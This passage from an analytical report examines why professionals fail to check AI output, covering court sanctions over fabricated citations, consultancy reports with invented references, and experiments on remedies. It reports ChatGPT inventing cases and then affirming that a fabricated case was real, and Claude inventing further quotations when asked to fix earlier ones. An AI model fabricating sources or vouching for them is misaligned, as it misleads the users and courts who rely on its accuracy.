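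If that is true, his reaction was a clear example of automation bias. But Castel did not believe everything Schwartz said about his state of mind, and a lawyer who already suspected the truth would have had reason to give the same explanation.

Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese*, a case it had fabricated, was real, and it replied that it was. In his first sworn statement, he implied that the answer had reassured him. In a later one, he said he had asked only after the court threatened sanctions, and that the answer had confirmed his suspicions.

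The court had ordered copies of the decisions before it threatened sanctions, and Schwartz had supplied excerpts from ChatGPT. Castel describes the legal analysis in *Varghese* as "gibberish". The excerpt opens with a claim over one man's death, then turns to another man who couldn't board an overbooked flight. LoDuca saw the excerpts before he signed the statement submitting them, and testified that it never crossed his mind that the cases were bogus. Castel imposed a joint penalty of $5,000 on the two lawyers and their firm.

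### Five signatures on one brief

By 2025, lawyers had heard many warnings about cases invented by AI. That July, five lawyers for a patent owner signed two briefs containing ChatGPT's errors. In *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc.* (2026), the federal court for the District of Kansas lists 11 problems in one brief, including a nonexistent case, quotations that did not appear in the cited cases, and real decisions that did not support the argument. The other brief repeated some of these errors.

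The court ordered all five to explain themselves under penalty of perjury:

| Lawyer | Role | What he did before the briefs were filed |
|---|---|---|
| Sandeep Seth | Outside co-counsel | Wrote the faulty sections, using ChatGPT twice to find cases |
| Michael Doell | Junior lawyer | Added exhibit numbers and suggested small typographical changes to Seth's draft |
| David Cooper | Local counsel | Read both briefs in full on the day they were due |
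| Christopher Joe | Lead lawyer | Read neither |
| Kenneth Kula | Senior lawyer | Read neither, and was abroad on holiday at the time of filing |

None of them checked the citations in the faulty sections. Joe and Kula accepted the text unread, but Cooper read every page and understood the arguments. He looked nothing up because no quotation or citation caught his attention. In an earlier filing, he had noticed an incomplete citation, found the original case and corrected it, but ChatGPT's citations were well formed. This fits the fluency explanation, though it is only one lawyer's account.

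The five did not decide independently whether to check, because the other four were relying on Seth. Joe's firm also banned AI, and its lawyers argued that they had no reason to suspect that Seth, who worked elsewhere, had used it. If the five had decided independently, each with an even chance of checking, the chance that none of them checked would have been only about 3 percent.

The four co-signers were therefore deferring to an experienced colleague and did not know they were relying on a machine. This differs from automation bias. Before AI, lawyers could usually assume that a colleague had not invented a case. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* summarises *Garner v. Kadince*, a 2025 Utah case in which a law clerk used ChatGPT for a petition that neither lawyer reviewed before filing. The lawyers said they had not known that AI was involved. When AI text arrives under a colleague's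 name, reviewers may check it as they would check the colleague's own work.

Seth told the court that he had been caring for dying relatives. He said he had meant to check the citations, but either thought he already had or was too distracted. That sounds more like a lapse of attention than a decision that checking wasn't worthwhile. But he also claimed that humans wrote roughly 95 percent of the brief, which the judge rejected after comparing the brief with its corrected version. Lawyers' sworn accounts are most convincing when they admit something damaging, such as not having read a brief, and less convincing when they give the reasons for it.

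Overstock's lawyers exposed the errors in their reply, which included a table of the faulty citations. Eight days later, Seth's side asked to correct the brief. The judge learned of the problem only when she reviewed the filings several months later. The District of Kansas fined Seth $5,000 and Joe and Kula $3,000 each. It did not fine Doell, because his superiors had not expected him to check Seth's work.

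### A check that worked, and was then undone

In *Brooks v. Lowes Home Centers*, decided in Louisiana in May 2026, a lawyer had Claude write a brief and gave the draft to a law clerk, who found invented quotations. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the new version without reviewing it. The judge said that "Claude just made up more stuff," as quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Instead, Claude Just Made Up More Stuff* (2026).

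The clerk's discovery should have made the lawyer more suspicious of the next version, since it showed that Claude had invented quotations in this very brief. He may have assumed that the brief had already passed review. But an AI system's correction is a new suggestion, and the clerk had checked only the old one. The judge noticed the remaining errors himself, according to AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), and fined the lawyer $1,000.

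In *Mata* and *Lexos*, the opposing lawyers had the time, training and incentive to look for mistakes. Even that safeguard can fail, as in a Mississippi case AFP describes, where lawyers on both sides submitted AI-assisted briefs that cited nonexistent cases.

### Reports for clients

Most office documents, unlike court filings, have no opponent to check them. In October 2025, Deloitte Australia agreed to refund part of its fee of about A$440,000 for a government report on the computer system that penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney academic, had found that the report cited research that did not exist. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. In the corrected version, Deloitte disclosed that it had used a language model.

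The following year, a report on AI by KPMG, another large consulting firm, was found to contain many AI hallucinations. Hale (2026) reported the errors for the technology site TechRadar in *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of...AI hallucinations*. The article included a warning from GPTZero, which makes AI-detection software, that invented citations were becoming more common.

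Both firms' reports presumably went through more than one person before publication, but the errors show that nobody successfully checked the faulty references. Unlike the lawyers in *Lexos*, the consultants did not have to explain individually what they had read, so it is unclear whether reviewers skipped the references, glanced at them or never saw the draft.

### Charlotin's count

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps the best-known record of such cases in court. It contained 2,334 cases as of late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

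Charlotin includes a decision if the court discusses AI use more than in passing and finds, or implies, that someone relied on hallucinated material. As an exception, he also includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed, a choice he describes as a judgement call. He does not try to count fabricated citations that no court addressed.

Most of the people involved were representing themselves. Vaquill, a legal data company, counted 1,492 American cases in the records it downloaded on October 12, 2026. Self-represented people accounted for 885 (59 percent) and lawyers for 587 (39 percent). UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) had reported a similar split in June.

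Only the lawyers' cases are evidence about trained professionals. A person without a lawyer may have no colleague to review a brief and may not know how to look up a decision, so checking is harder for them. Not all of the lawyers' cases led to punishment. Vaquill found that only 116 of the 587 were marked as involving a professional sanction, and some entries record just a warning.

American cases involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and had reached 361 for 2026 by October 12. But across all countries and types of litigant, Robert's quarterly figures for 2026 fell from 462 to 435 and then 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter.

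The decline may be partly an illusion, because cases can take months to enter the database. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 in late December 2025. The total has since grown by 1,622, but the quarterly figures for 2026 add up to only 1,390. If those figures are based on case dates, about 230 of the additions must be cases from before 2026 that Charlotin added late. Adding 86 more third-quarter cases would bring that quarter up to the first quarter's present total.

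Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better AI. If he is right, the fall is not evidence that people are checking more.

### The missing denominator

These cases establish that unchecked AI text can pass through trained professionals and several layers of review. They don't show how often it does. To calculate a rate, researchers would need to know how many AI-assisted documents people filed or delivered, including the ones they checked properly, and nobody has counted those. The number of recorded cases depends on several unknowns:

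recorded cases = AI-assisted filings × share with fabricated material × share of those that end up in the database

Two invented court systems could produce the same count with very different levels of care:

| | AI-assisted filings | Share with fabricated material | Share of those recorded | Recorded cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First system | 1,000,000 | 0.2% | 50% | 1,000 |
| Second system | 100,000 | 10% | 10% | 1,000 |

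Fabricated material is 50 times as common in the second system's filings, but a database would show no difference. In July 2025, Charlotin told NPR (2025) that he suspected there were "many, many, many more" cases than he had found. In November 2026, he told Robert that he didn't think there were that many, "all things considered". Both statements could be true, since the first was about cases missing from the database and the second seems to compare the total with the amount of legal work.

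A rise in recorded errors doesn't necessarily mean that people have become less careful. AFP reported in June 2026 that hallucinations in court filings had increased eightfold in a year, according to Charlotin's data. If people were just as careful as before, the count would still have risen eightfold if AI use had quadrupled and courts and researchers had become twice as likely to detect and record each error.

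AI use has grown. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, cites a survey in which 96 percent of summer associates (law students working temporarily at firms) used AI at work, up from 80 percent a year earlier. Judges and opposing lawyers have more reason to be suspicious than they did in 2023, and Charlotin has built software that looks for invented references.

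Even the share of filings with fabricated material would not measure checking directly:

share with fabricated material = share in which the AI fabricates something × share of those in which nobody catches it

If an AI system fabricates something in 10 percent of drafts and lawyers miss it in 20 percent of those, 2 percent of filings will contain a fabrication. If a better system fabricates something in only 4 percent of drafts but lawyers miss it half the time, the share of filings with a fabrication is still 2 percent, even though lawyers have become much worse at catching the errors.

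The rate of fabricated citations is easier to estimate in academic papers, because researchers can check the references in all of them, not only in those that caused trouble. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 hallucinated citations appeared in 2025. That is about one for every 755 references in the sample, but the sample includes earlier years, so the share for 2025 must be higher. If a quarter of the references were in 2025 papers, for example, it would be about one in 190.

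Yin also found that preprint moderators and journals caught only a fraction of these errors. But the rate of false references does not measure how many references went unread, because an audit for errors would miss a genuine reference that an author copied from a chatbot without opening the paper.

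## Attempts to make people check more

Looking up a case takes little time, yet many lawyers who received invented cases from a chatbot did not look them up. Researchers have tried to get people to check more by having them think before they see an AI's answer, asking them for reasons, making checks easier, marking doubtful answers, and changing what they are paid for.

A remedy can reduce the harm from wrong advice without making anyone more discerning. Suppose Ana accepts 90 percent of an assistant's paragraphs, whether they are right or wrong, and a warning lowers both rates to 60 percent. If 5 of every 100 paragraphs are wrong, she now rejects one or two more of the wrong ones and 28 or 29 more of the right ones. She still accepts right and wrong paragraphs at the same rate, so she is no better at telling them apart. To show that a remedy improves judgement, researchers have to report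 its effect on the acceptance of both right and wrong advice.

### Thinking before the answer arrives

In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues tested "cognitive forcing functions", a term from medicine and aviation for procedures that interrupt quick, intuitive decisions. Participants decided for themselves before seeing the AI's advice, waited for it, or asked for it. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), such designs reduced overreliance, but people often found the most effective ones frustrating or cumbersome.

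Making people wait for an answer does not seem, by itself, to make them check it more. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026), 240 people used GPT-4o for three short tasks, such as writing a slogan or improving an email. The chatbot started its answers after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. The delay did not significantly change how often people sent prompts, copied text or pasted it. But people who waited 9 or 20 seconds rated the answers as more thoughtful, at about 6.1 out of 7, compared with 5.8 for those who waited 2 seconds.

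Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, 43 took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing. A pause may therefore make an answer seem more authoritative. Only five said they had used the time, for example to reread the instructions. Tan and colleagues planted no errors, so their experiment can't show whether anyone read more critically after a longer wait.

In *Who Thinks First?*, Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effect of thinking from the effect of waiting. They asked 398 people to write an essay about the four-day working week, using summaries of four sources. One group worked without AI, and another could ask a chatbot for a draft from the start. A third group began with a chatbot tutor and could request drafts only after software detected a position and a supporting argument in their essay. A fourth group also began with the tutor, but each member could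 request drafts after the same delay as a matched member of the third group, whatever they had written. Everyone then judged, without AI help, eight AI-written passages about the same sources. Half the passages contained an error.

People who had to state a position first spent longer on their essays than people with immediate access to drafts, but judged the passages faster. Total time did not differ significantly between the groups. Those who stated a position first also judged the passages faster than the group that had only waited. They were better at naming the type of error, but about equally accurate at detecting errors.

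The main gain was therefore in speed. Even that is uncertain, because Su and colleagues recruited the waiting group later instead of randomly assigning people to it with the others. The passages were also unrelated to the participants' own essays, so the experiment does not show whether thinking first kept errors out of their work.

Thinking before using AI may not always be worthwhile. Su and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhi and colleagues in which early access to AI improved people's critical thinking when they were short of time, but could harm it when they had enough time.

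### Asking for reasons

In their experiment on written justifications, Tao and colleagues examined how students responded to both good and bad advice. Each student received eight AI suggestions for revising a proposal they had just written. Four were flawed, including one that offered a fabricated theory with invented references.

| | Accept or reject | Accept or reject, with a written reason |
|---|---|---|
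| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| Discrimination | 16 points | 45 points |
| Students who accepted all eight | 31% | 16% |
| Median time for those who accepted all eight | 53 seconds | 123 seconds |
| Median time for the others | 121 seconds | 297 seconds |

Students who had to give reasons became more discerning rather than just warier. The fall in their acceptance of flawed suggestions is clear, though the small rise for sound ones could be due to chance.

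Among students who did not accept everything, giving reasons added about three minutes and stopped roughly one flawed suggestion per student. If only one suggestion in 20 were flawed and the effect stayed the same, stopping one would take about half an hour of extra work. By the earlier inequality, that would be worthwhile only if accepting a flawed suggestion were worse than losing half an hour.

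Many of the reasons were shallow. Students accepted flawed suggestions with comments such as "worth adding", and some gave the same reason for rejecting every flawed one. Only 14 of the students who rejected the fabricated theory said it was false or doubtful. Another 18 rejected it solely because it contradicted their hypothesis or was irrelevant to it. These 18 made the right decision, but like the writers in Bhat's interviews, they judged the suggestion by whether they agreed with it, and might have accepted an equally false theory that supported their case.

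Asking students for a reason may also make them suspect that something is wrong. Tao and colleagues argue that suspicion alone would have made students reject more of the sound suggestions too. That is good evidence against blanket suspicion, but students who suspected that some suggestions were flawed could also have become more discerning by reading all of them more carefully.

Ghosh and colleagues tried asking people set questions instead. They had 214 people review AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. One group had to identify the assumptions behind steps in the plan, and a second had to consider what would happen if an important step changed. A third group answered both sets of questions, and a fourth answered neither.

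According to the abstract, the questions about assumptions "most effectively reduced overreliance". People who answered them accepted significantly fewer flawed drafts than people who answered the what-if questions. But neither group differed significantly from people who had no questions, so the questions about assumptions may have reduced overreliance, or the what-if questions may have increased it.

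A further analysis, which adjusts for differences between participants and tasks, contradicts the raw results. It puts the odds of accurate feedback 55 percent lower with the questions about assumptions than with no questions, whereas the raw results show higher accuracy with those questions. It also shows higher accuracy on the tasks that contained errors, where the raw results show lower accuracy. The researchers may have coded the outcome backwards.

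Overall workload did not differ significantly between the groups. People who had to answer both sets of questions rated them the most helpful, but did not accept significantly fewer flawed drafts than the other groups. People's opinion of a remedy is therefore a poor guide to how well it works.

### Making checks easier

In the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, explanations reduced overreliance only when they made the AI's answer easier to check. For example, people can trace a highlighted route through a maze to see whether it hits a wall.

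A chatbot's explanation is usually harder to test because it consists of more claims. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 308 people who used a language model to answer factual questions. Explanations made them rely more on its answers, whether right or wrong. Ana's warning had the opposite effect, but explanations are no better at improving judgement.

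Clickable sources did better, increasing reliance on right answers and reducing it on wrong ones. Explanations that contradicted themselves could also reduce reliance on wrong answers if people noticed the contradiction. Both results fit the idea that easier checks help, because a link saves the reader a search and a contradiction is visible in the text itself.

Sources, however, are a safeguard only if they exist and people read them. In everyday use, people click on few of the sources that chatbots provide, and an unopened source may only make an answer look better supported. One of Tao's students commented "extra evidence always nice" when accepting the fabricated theory.

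The similarity display by Welzel and Vincent makes borrowing easier to see, but it leaves the facts as hard to check as before.

### Marking doubtful answers

An AI system can also indicate which answers need checking. *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested this in a preregistered experiment with 404 people. According to Welzel and Vincent's summary, people were less likely to rely on wrong answers when the AI expressed uncertainty, though the effect depended on the wording.

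Such phrases improve judgement only if they accompany wrong answers more often than right ones. Suppose people follow 90 percent of plain answers and 50 percent of hedged ones, and have no other way to tell right from wrong:

| Share of answers hedged | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of right, 40% of wrong | 74% | 74% | 0 points |
| 20% of right, 60% of wrong | 82% | 66% | 16 points |

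In the second row, people make better decisions without checking anything, because the AI's hedges show them which answers are more likely to be wrong. This seems achievable in principle, since Steyvers and colleagues found that models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than readers could.

A permanent warning doesn't show which answers are more likely to be wrong, because it applies equally to every answer. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, 2024), 400 people answered logic questions or estimated quantities from images with a language model's help. The experiment tested a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of words with high model uncertainty, and advice that implied an answer without stating it. All three reduced overreliance in at least some settings but generally didn't improve appropriate reliance. In some settings, people also became more confident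 after wrongly following or rejecting the advice.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) takes this as evidence that warnings change people's awareness more readily than their behaviour. But if people follow wrong advice less often, their behaviour has changed. The problem is that they may also be rejecting good advice.

Tao's students also saw a note saying that AI content can include mistakes, and almost a third of those who did not have to give reasons still accepted everything. Because all the students saw it, the experiment can't show whether the note had any effect.

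Gao and colleagues tried a less intrusive approach with AI-assisted writing. They found that people relied less on an AI when given a description of values it might have. The description doesn't identify which suggestions are poor, so people may again have relied on the AI less only because they were warier.

### When the AI gives no advice

An AI system can also withhold advice when it is likely to be wrong. This prevents people from accepting bad advice, but it may change how they treat the advice they do receive. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* with 455 people who made eight personal finance decisions. For each decision, they chose an option, saw the AI's response and could then change their choice.

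One group received AI advice on every decision. The researchers told the other group that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help, and this group saw "No advice available" on two decisions. The researchers then compared how often each group switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two decisions, when everyone received advice.

| How people rated their own financial skill | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
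|---|---|---|
| Top 30 percent | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

Abstention made people who considered themselves skilled more willing to accept advice. The others became less willing, though this could be due to chance. The difference between the two groups' responses was statistically significant.

All the advice was right, so this experiment can't show whether abstention affects the acceptance of wrong advice. Each decision also had two good options, and some people switched from one to the other. Still, an exploratory analysis suggests that abstention helped the self-rated experts finish with a good option more often. The same willingness to accept advice could do harm with a less reliable system.

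The self-rated experts also found an AI that sometimes abstained less mentally demanding, rating the burden at 2.1 out of 5 instead of 2.6. Wolczynski and colleagues say that this lower burden accounts for the difference in acceptance, but they estimate that it raised acceptance by only about 2.3 percentage points, out of a total rise of 15.

The AI abstained at random, regardless of how likely it was to be right. A real system would presumably abstain when it was least reliable, and people might then reasonably check the answers it gives less carefully. They could still miss errors in those answers.

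### Paying for originality

People may also check more when they gain something by it. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, money combined with feedback made people much more likely to override wrong answers. Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, tested incentives in open-ended writing, where the incentives could affect how much AI text people kept.

In the first experiment, 200 people wrote a short story, and in the second, 400 people wrote a pitch for a digital camera. Half could use a chatbot. The researchers offered some participants a bonus for being more original than their competitors, and others a bonus for organisation, technique or clear communication.

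Among people with AI, those rewarded for originality wrote more varied pitches than those rewarded for quality. The difference was significant on six of seven main measures. The stories mostly differed in the same way, but this could be due to chance. In both experiments, texts written with AI were still generally more alike than those written without it.

Among people writing with AI, about 91 percent of story writers and 83 percent of pitch writers requested at least one complete draft. The first AI drafts were very similar, and many of the stories opened with "I woke up". People then edited these drafts and asked for changes, though some kept nearly everything.

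The bonus for originality seems to have worked mainly by reducing how much AI text people kept. In the median pitch, 67 percent of three-word sequences came from the AI when the bonus was for originality, and 87 percent when it was for quality. Extra prompting helped less, as story writers rewarded for originality spent up to 50 percent longer on their prompts without a comparable gain in variety. People with more experience of AI tended to keep more of its text.

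Originality came with modestly lower technical quality, as scored by a language model. The model also scored texts written with AI higher than those written without it, so people paid for quality had good reason to keep the AI's wording. Both groups responded sensibly to how they were paid.

Jo and Raghavan's experiment shows that people reject more AI text when they lose something by keeping it. But the researchers did not plant errors or measure whether people checked the text, and someone can make a pitch more original without confirming that the camera comes in the colours the pitch mentions. An employer who wants accurate reports would have to reward accuracy.

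### Whether the effects last

Su, Tao, Tan, Wolczynski and Jo all measured behaviour within a single session. A remedy that works by interrupting a habit may weaken as people get used to the interruption. Ana might write a careful reason for each decision on Monday and paste "fits the data" into every box by the end of the month. Some of Tao's students were repeating themselves within eight suggestions. Similarly, Anthropic's testers stopped fewer dangerous commands from coding agents after they had seen many permission requests.

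Some instructors in Australia already require students to log every decision about AI output and justify each one in 50 to 75 words, according to Tao and colleagues. At 40 words a minute, typing alone would take one to two minutes per decision, so students would have a strong incentive to let a chatbot write the log.

Tao and colleagues also describe a teaching programme by Alshehri and colleagues that combined such logs with instruction in working with AI. Afterward, students wrote more fluently and rated their own critical thinking higher. But the study did not measure how they responded to particular AI suggestions, and it could not separate the effects of the logs and the teaching. It is therefore weak evidence that training makes people check more.

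People also differ in how much friction they will tolerate. In *Drag or Traction* (2026), designers received deliberately unfinished AI output that they had to develop themselves. Some called this "liberating" and "like a game", while others found it only a drag. If people can choose their tools, those who most need the friction may be the first to turn it off.

### Which explanations the results favour

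The results fit the cost-benefit explanation best. People relied on AI more appropriately when sources made answers easier to check, and kept less of its text when they had a financial reason to. The effect of written reasons also fits, because students had to write something whether they accepted or rejected a suggestion, so skipping the reading would have saved them less effort than usual.

There is less evidence that changing the defaults makes people check more. Tao and colleagues included a third group who could accept all eight suggestions with one choice, as in many commercial tools. In that group, 32 percent accepted everything, compared with 31 percent of students who had to decide on each suggestion separately. The groups were too small to rule out a difference of about 16 points in either direction, but removing the accept-all option clearly did not solve the problem.

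The same comparison is weak evidence against inattention as the reason students accepted every suggestion. Deciding on each suggestion separately made students notice every one, yet about as many still accepted them all. But eight suggestions are probably too few for complacency to set in. Testing a remedy for complacency would require hundreds of suggestions, most of them correct.

Surface cues also matter, as the fluency explanation predicts. People relied more on wrong answers when the AI explained them, found answers more thoughtful after a longer wait, and were more cautious when the AI expressed doubt. But people in these experiments weren't told the AI's true error rate, so the cues may have worked only by changing their estimates of it, which would also fit the cost-benefit explanation.

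None of these explanations covers people who try to check but don't know enough to spot the mistake. Students who recognised Tao's fabricated theory often did so because they already knew something about learning theories. Tao and colleagues therefore warn that asking for reasons could help the best-prepared students most, widening the gap with the rest.
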